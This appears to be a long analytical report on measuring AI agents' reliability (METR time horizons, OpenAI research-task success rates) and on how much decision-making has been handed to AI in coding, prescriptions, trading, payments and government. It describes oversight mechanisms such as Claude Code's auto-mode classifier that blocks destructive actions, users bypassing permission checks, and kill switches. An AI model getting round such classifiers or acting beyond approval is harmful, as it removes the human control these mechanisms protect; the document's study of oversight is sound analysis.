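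By spring 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but its suite had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. A few lucky or unlucky runs could therefore change the result greatly, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 discussed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR tested the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and published the result in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

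In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were worse at tasks that needed judgement than at coding.

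### What an even chance leaves out

No company would let software pay its suppliers if half the payments went wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of today's AI, made this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in response to alarm over the Mythos result. He pointed out that the 80% horizon, the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, was much shorter than the 50% horizon, and that nobody had data for 95% or 99%.

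A simple model gives an idea of what those horizons might be. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If half its attempts survive the first *T* hours, half of the survivors survive the next *T* hours, and so on. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

In "Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?" (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length, much as radioactive atoms decay. He suggested that a long task is a chain of steps, and that one uncorrected mistake at any step ruins the result. On this model, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon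 of about 5.2 hours, a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about 1.4 minutes.

METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, shorter than Ord's model predicts. That alone is weak evidence against the model, because a 50% horizon of between 8.5 and 55 hours gives a prediction of between 2.7 and 18 hours. But other results also fall short. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR originally estimated Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, while Ord's model would have predicted about an hour and a half at 80%.

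One reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. If every attempt at a task of that length were a coin toss, GPT-5 would succeed in all six attempts on only about one task in 64. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With such a mix, many failures come early, on tasks the agent can't do, and few come later, on tasks it can. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes, which Ord's model leaves out. Ord presented his idea as tentative, and noted that people's success rates fall more slowly with length than a constant failure rate would predict.

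The shape of the curve matters a great deal at high success rates. The table extends three curves from the Mythos figures, taking 16 hours as the 50% horizon. The logistic curve uses METR's formula, and in the last curve the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Both curves pass through the measured 80% figure. The bottom row applies each curve to an accounts office where a clerk takes one minute per invoice.

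| | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% horizon | 1.4 minutes | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Wrong payments in 3,000 | 2 | 9 | 18 |

The bottom row extrapolates from software tasks to a different kind of work, so it is not a sound basis for planning an accounts department. But the answers differ by a factor of eight even though all three curves agree on the 50% horizon. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon for similar reasons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and faulty scoring on a few could make the result unreliable. If one task in a hundred is scored so that correct answers count as failures, even a perfect agent would score 99%.

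The uneven results could make delegation easier. A company could hand over only the one-third of two-hour tasks at which the agent always succeeds, provided it can tell beforehand which tasks those are.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

METR's older tasks came with clear instructions and a score at the end, and few of them penalized mistakes. Jobs that people needed done provide better evidence about unattended work. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

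Success also depended on the kind of work. The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

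Better models may not explain all of the rise since March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even with the same model. They could also have started delegating more ambitious tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Success is also difficult to judge. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier and excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier might miss some of those mistakes.

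These figures allow another rough check of Ord's model. It assumes a constant failure rate, so doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks therefore implies about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reported 35%. For March, the model predicts 5%, and the figure was 13%. Agents succeeded on longer tasks more often than the model predicts, perhaps because researchers delegate a long task only when they think it suits the agent.

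The same pattern is bad for unattended work, because a curve that falls slowly on long tasks also rises slowly toward 100% on short ones. Naam used the OpenAI data, and similar data from Google, to estimate 80% horizons for real research work. Benchmark scores for the same models would suggest horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google estimate. Naam also estimated that the best models on 1 September had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the OpenAI estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. The OpenAI estimate grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

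The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rather than from METR's measurements. Some of the researchers' requests may also have been impossible. If a tenth of the short requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 90% of them, which would shorten the estimated 80% horizon for any agent. Even so, an agent can have a horizon of many hours on tidy tasks and still fail on a large share of the short tasks people give it at work.

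OpenAI's staff still find the agents valuable. In an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time can be very useful to someone who checks its results, because trying again takes little effort.

### Tasks without a right answer

Models did worse on the new open-ended tasks in METR's November update. In one, they had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI companies train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. The choice of a research direction can't be checked as quickly, so progress may well be slower there.

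METR also compared people and agents by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget and the person is better value above it. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500.

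Six models then had up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the longest expenditure horizon was $3,300. These figures are rough because the human estimate came partly from interviews with two contributors, and stronger models have appeared since. The contest has an exact score, which should make it easier for an AI than most research. The hard part seems to be finding an idea worth trying, and the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

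People still supplied most of the ideas at OpenAI in 2026, but AI's share was growing. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

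### Faster progress with people still involved

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which moved several forecasters' dates in November, measured how fast the company's models were improving and how much of the increase came from AI, rather than autonomy. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR had internal test scores, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff.

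On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR reported that the pace of progress had doubled, but this was an overall judgement, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

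Staff guessed much higher, with some saying in informal polls on the company's messaging system that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people had given them with little thought, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. By Amdahl's law, if half of the work becomes 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

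METR reports hearing that AI had sped up research mainly by working with people rather than through "fully autonomous contributions", according to passages of its assessment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that, according to METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. His statement is reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

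METR also listed reasons why it might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But automating more of the research could push the rate higher still. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

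### How the forecasts fared

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters for predictions precise enough to check. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of a survey that opened on 20 April and asked the panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published the Mythos figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the rise that experts expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

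The same experts gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from the Mythos figure, it would reach eight hours in about six months. The experts must have expected progress to slow sharply, or distrusted the trend.

The panel had also underestimated progress the year before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey about AI performance on a test of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five of fifteen problems, so luck may have played a part.

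People who followed the trend closely were also surprised. In January 2026, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. These errors, like the earlier ones in mathematics, were all underestimates of progress on tests with checkable answers.

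Forecasts of more general ability are much harder to compare, because the answers depend on how the question is asked. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by staff. The survey's median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the time it takes to put technology to use, but Grace's team had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so much of the gap seems to come from asking about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other.

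Even when the definition is the same, the way a question is asked can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Researchers give earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% than when asked for the chance by a given year. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence is the expected year in which most of the panel will agree that such AI exists, assuming they do so before 2100, and experts might take years to agree. A ten-year difference between two surveys may therefore come from their questions rather than from disagreement about AI.

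### Testing for rare failures

To show how soon AI can work unattended, testers would have to measure reliability at 99% or 99.9% on messy work where mistakes have serious consequences. As with deaths in driverless cars, measuring such rare failures takes many trials. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Six attempts at each of METR's 228 tasks give only 1,368 attempts, spread across tasks that range in length from seconds to days.

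An accounts office could collect the data from its ordinary work. For several months, the agent and a clerk would decide on every invoice separately, and only the clerk's decision would take effect. An auditor would examine every disagreement, and a sample of the agreements in case both were wrong. The trial should include forged invoices, missing documents and suppliers who argue. The auditor should also record how much each mistake would have cost and whether the agent had asked for help. An agent that handles 95% of invoices correctly and passes the rest to a clerk is safer to leave unsupervised than one that gets 99% right but presents its errors as finished work.

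Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show how fast reliability is improving. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data suggests much slower growth on real work, even at an 80% success rate. If the 99% horizon on real invoices were one minute of a clerk's work today and doubled every four months, it would reach eight minutes in a year.

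## How much decision-making has been handed over so far

Test scores can't show how many decisions machines already make, because people sometimes let software act alone before it is reliable enough and sometimes keep approving its work long after they need to. The best records of what people let software do come from programming, because the company that sells a coding agent can count how often the agent asks for permission and how often the programmer grants it.

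### What programmers let agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic studied its use in early 2026, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. With full auto-approval switched on, the agent acts without asking and the programmer can watch and stop it, which puts the programmer on the loop, at about level 7.

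Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user stops it.

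Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That may be right, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns, and the logs don't record whether anyone was looking at the screen. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so a person with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

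The study also covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

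Claude did the grading because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. When staff checked a set of its answers, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Those errors make the 73% figure too high. Customers may also review the work somewhere Anthropic can't see, which would make the figure too low. "Involved in some way" is also a looser standard than having a human in the loop.

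The 0.8% offers only limited reassurance, because it amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and a small edit to a file counts the same as a bank transfer. Some of the most autonomous agents were trading cryptocurrency for profit, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test.

People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step is impractical when there are thousands. But Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where it stopped by itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches. Programmers who auto-approve every action can therefore still make some of the larger decisions.

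### Whether people hold back more than they need to

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns have grown longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so something other than the models' ability was probably limiting turn length, such as users' trust or the size of the tasks they thought to assign.

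Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is weaker evidence for an overhang, where users give a model less freedom than it can handle, because a better model would produce the same result without one.

Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, but acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with how long the agent runs. At that success rate, a programmer who won't leave the agent alone with such a task isn't being overcautious.

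The median turn length stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. An overhang probably exists for some users and tasks, but the study doesn't measure how much more freedom they could have given Claude before mistakes increased. All the data came from one company's customers, and the strongest findings came from programmers, who can usually test an agent's work by running it.

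### A new default

In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code stopped asking most users for permission to act unless they chose to be asked. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, a separate automated check called a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

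Large business customers still had to opt in at first, but were due to get the same default later. On 22 October Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, which extended it to people who don't write code.

Anthropic's usage figures suggest many people had already stopped checking. Users approved 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic also cited an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

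A 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they evidently do refuse when asked about the direction of the work rather than about one command among hundreds. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands.

Users who had set their own default kept it, but anyone who had never opened the settings moved from level 5 to level 7 because a company changed its product. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in longer unattended work, reports that adopters on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests in auto mode, though people who choose a new feature may be more productive anyway.

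Much of the human checking now happens after the agent finishes its work. At the self-driving company Nuro, research agents work overnight in auto mode and deliver finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. Adobe's engineers likewise review finished changes to its pricing pages. Both companies let agents run commands without approval, so they have handed over nearly all decisions about individual commands, but people still make nearly all decisions about what to release.

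The same distinction helps explain why developers' stated preferences seem more cautious than their behaviour. In a survey of Microsoft developers that Choudhuri and colleagues published in July 2026, the median accepted level was for AI to produce the work but for nothing to take effect until the developer signs it off. A developer can hold that view and still let an agent run its own commands for hours.

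Their answers varied with the type of work, but years in the profession made no clear difference. Compared with ordinary development, the odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were 1.67 times as high for testing, code review and security, 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 0.33 times as high for work such as mentoring and communication. For design and mentoring, the median developer wanted only suggestions. People with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy, which fits Anthropic's finding about experienced users. But Microsoft sells AI tools, and its developers may be more comfortable with them than programmers elsewhere.

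People are delegating more work to AI as well as giving it more freedom in each session. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Eye tests and prescriptions

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first medical program allowed to make a diagnosis on its own. It looks for diabetic eye disease. An assistant in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's retinas, and the program reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist or be tested again in a year. No specialist reads the photographs. In a trial with 900 patients, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that the program detected 87% of those with more than mild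 disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

In the four-stage scheme, IDx-DR takes over the analysis, but an eye specialist still decides on treatment. Doctors have been slow to use such programs. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of US insurance claims up to June 2023 and found only two kinds of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims. One was diabetic eye screening, though more than 30 million people in the US have diabetes.

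In January 2026 Utah went further and announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and doctors check its output for the first 250 patients. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. State and federal law don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and the federal regulator signalled that it would not intervene.

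The program does not yet routinely renew prescriptions without a doctor, though news reports often describe it as doing so. A doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, according to Origo's Hungarian report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (October 2026). After nine months the pilot was at level 5.

Results from the first five months give some idea of what would happen without that approval. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the remaining 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result.

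Out of 100 requests, the system alone would have renewed about six or seven that a doctor would have held back. It also sent doctors about nine that they thought it could have renewed itself. A disagreement doesn't mean a patient was harmed, since a missing blood test may turn out to be normal once it is done. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has begun an independent review.

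Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) reported in July that Utah's medical licensing board wanted the pilot stopped. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list. In October, the state approved a program that writes first-time prescriptions. Patients scan their faces with a Nolla Health app that scores their acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

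Nolla's agreement sets out three stages for the handover. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the prescriptions weekly, which is level 7. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, so up to 90% could go out without a doctor ever reading them. A patient may have used the wrong cream for a week before anybody notices. With acne creams the likely result is red or peeling skin, but the wrong blood pressure drug could do serious harm in that time.

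Two other new pilots also begin with human review. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI, which handles refills for stable adults, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor exercises. Neither may reduce this review without the regulators' written permission.

### Trading and payments

Share trading is the clearest example of people fully handing over individual decisions to software. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission cited estimates that high-frequency trading firms accounted for half or more of the volume in US shares. Nobody at these firms approves each order, because the price would change before they could read it. People choose the strategy, set the limits and watch the totals. Even the last check before an order reaches the exchange is usually automatic, because US rules adopted that year require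 brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits. Software also accepts or declines bank card purchases within seconds, and customers can dispute them later.

Financial firms have not given general-purpose AI the freedom they give conventional trading programs. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report from November. This is presumably because a conventional program follows a strategy that people have tested on years of past prices, while a general-purpose AI might choose a trade for reasons nobody had anticipated.

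The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published a survey in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments.

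Shoppers may hand payment decisions to AI agents sooner than banks do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a customer approve a specific basket of goods at a specific price, which is level 5. It also lets a customer sign instructions beforehand, such as "buy two concert tickets when they go on sale, for at most €200", so that the agent can pay without the customer present. In Britain such payments are still at an early stage. Legal 500 reports that applications to the FCA's testing programmes rose by about half in a year and included several pilots of payments by agents.

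Senior officials at the Bank of England disagree less than their statements suggest about how much control people should keep over AI. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to approve everything an agent does (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In a November interview with Politico, he said that AI must stay under human control and that lawmakers should set its limits (Sabah, 2026, *BoE'den yapay zeka uyarısı*, a Turkish account of the interview). A kill switch lets a person stop an agent without requiring anyone to approve each action, so Bailey's proposal is compatible with Breeden's view.

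The same month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned more specifically that many agents might react to the same information at once and make markets more volatile, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee was describing what could happen as use grows, because few of the surveyed firms have given agents that much authority yet. People still make the Bank's own most important decision, which is where to set interest rates. Bailey told the BBC that AI speeds up the work behind that decision but is "not taking a decision", according to KBC's *AI boom could trigger market shocks, Bank of England boss warns*.

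### Tax, benefits and visas

Governments have handed over many routine decisions, mostly to fixed rules and older statistical models. Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue an assessment without any official looking at the return. A risk filter sends unusual returns to officials, and the system must also send them a random sample for full examination. A taxpayer who thinks an official should handle the case can say so in a special field on the form, which takes the return out of automatic processing. For all other returns, the tax office's computer decides and then sends the taxpayer the result, which is level 7.

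How much is delegated in the British benefits system depends on the decision. In Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, the monthly payment is a delegated decision, because software recalculates it from the wages that employers report, with no official involved. The department that runs Universal Credit has also used machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments, but a member of staff then reviews the claim, so formally the software only supports the decision. As with Durham's police officers, staff might mostly follow the flag. Automated benefits systems have caused scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, so staff review may not protect claimants much.

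Canada has automated part of the approval process for visitor visas, but only an officer can refuse an application. In 2018 its immigration department began using a model to sort applications from China and India, and later extended it to other countries. The model can find the most routine applicants eligible without an officer's review, though an officer still checks whether there are security or criminal grounds for keeping them out. Applicants can still lose time because of how the model sorts their applications.

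Regulators have started to use agents too. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* reports that the FCA plans a "market first responder" agent to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report their trades, using a billion rows of data a day. The FCA wants to free its staff for complex cases. Nobody could read that much data, so the agent will at least choose which cases people see. It is not yet clear whether the agent will also act on them.

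### What adoption surveys count

A company can use AI without letting it make decisions. In the Bank of England's survey, 86% of 196 firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed. A firm counts towards that total whether an employee asks a chatbot to shorten an email or a program rejects a mortgage application.

The results also depend on which firms answer. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 16% of all businesses, and 21% of those in finance and real estate, had adopted AI. The Bank's figure for financial firms a few months earlier was 75%. Firm size probably explains much of the difference, because large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones and the Bank's respondents include many of the largest.

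Survey results on agents vary even more. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports that 30% used agents and another 25% were testing them, compared with 80% using them in the British survey. In a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those had given them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That may be compatible with the Bank of England's 2%, because the Bank counted only broad autonomy, while the 93% could include firms whose agents have some autonomy, such as filing emails without asking.

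### What the first fields have in common

The table lists some of these decisions, with the level in use, how easily someone can undo a mistake and how soon anyone is likely to notice it. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Decision | Level | Undoing a mistake | Noticing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent runs a command | 7 in auto mode | Usually easy, from saved versions | Often within minutes |
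| Company releases the finished code | Usually 5 | Possible, but users may already have suffered | Hours to months |
| Program places a high-speed trade | 7 or above | Hard | Seconds to minutes |
| Tax office assesses a routine return | 7 | Taxpayer can object | Weeks, if the bill is too high |
| App prescribes acne cream | 5, then 7 | Stop using the cream | About a week |
| AI renews a heart or diabetes drug | 5 | Stop the drug, but harm may remain | Days to months |
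| Bank's AI agent pays a new supplier | Rarely above 5 | Hard once the money has gone | Days to weeks |

With the coding agent, the tax return and the acne cream, errors generally do little harm and can be reversed, and feedback is quick. The same factors help explain why the heart drug and the bank payment stay at level 5. Anthropic says it is an open question whether other fields will adopt agents as programmers have. It notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, which could slow the growth of trust.

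High-speed trading is an exception, because its mistakes can be very expensive and hard to reverse. Traders handed decisions to computers because people were too slow to compete, then relied on automatic limits to contain the damage. Navies let some defensive guns fire automatically at incoming missiles because people would react too slowly. Automated eye screening is another exception, because a missed case may go unnoticed until the next test a year later. It is attractive because it lets patients get tested in places with too few specialists.

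In most of these cases, though, people could specify in advance which decisions the machine may make and which it must refer to a person. A trading firm sets a maximum position, Utah lists the eight creams it allows, and Germany's filter sends unusual tax returns to an official. Such limits are much harder to set for choosing a business strategy or mentoring a new colleague, where developers wanted AI to do the least. The examples are also limited to cases with published records, so they may not represent all the decisions that companies have handed over without announcing it.

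### How to measure the shift

Whoever wants to know how far delegation has gone first has to choose what to count. Let *d* be 1 for a decision that takes effect without a person's prior approval and 0 for any other, and let *w* be how much that decision matters. The share handed over is then

Σ*wd* / Σ*w*

Suppose a bank's software approves 10,000 card payments averaging €40 in one day, while its staff approve ten mortgages averaging €300,000. Software made 99.9% of these decisions by number, but only about 12% by value. Both measures are valid, so a forecast that machines will make "most decisions" could come true by number decades before it does by value.

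Companies already hold most of the data needed to measure how much decision-making they have handed to AI. It is in their approval settings and in logs of how often people refuse approval and how long they take to decide. Counting a payment as a human decision would be misleading if the clerk spent a second and a half on it. AI developers could publish the same figures for their products, using common definitions, since Anthropic's numbers don't cover agents built on other companies' models.

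Inspecting the software would help where logs are missing. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent from its code, without running it on a task. An inspector could see from the code whether the agent can send money and whether it must wait for approval first, but not whether anyone reads the request before approving it.

Above all, surveys need to repeat the same question. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 2% of AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey made fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 figure was also 2%, but it was a share of firms rather than uses, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed. If the next two surveys asked each firm what proportion of its AI systems' decisions take effect before anyone approves them, the answers would show whether firms were handing over more decision-making.

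## Whether a person who checks the machine improves the decision

A payment that a clerk approves counts as a human decision, even if the clerk approves everything. The clerk's check improves the decisions only if it stops some of the bad payments without stopping too many good ones. Psychologists began studying how well people do this decades before anyone sold an AI agent, first in factories and aircraft.

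### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Engineers who automated chemical plants and power stations often regarded the human operator as the unreliable part. They automated as much of the operator's work as they could and left the tasks they did not know how to automate. The operator then had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly suited to both jobs.

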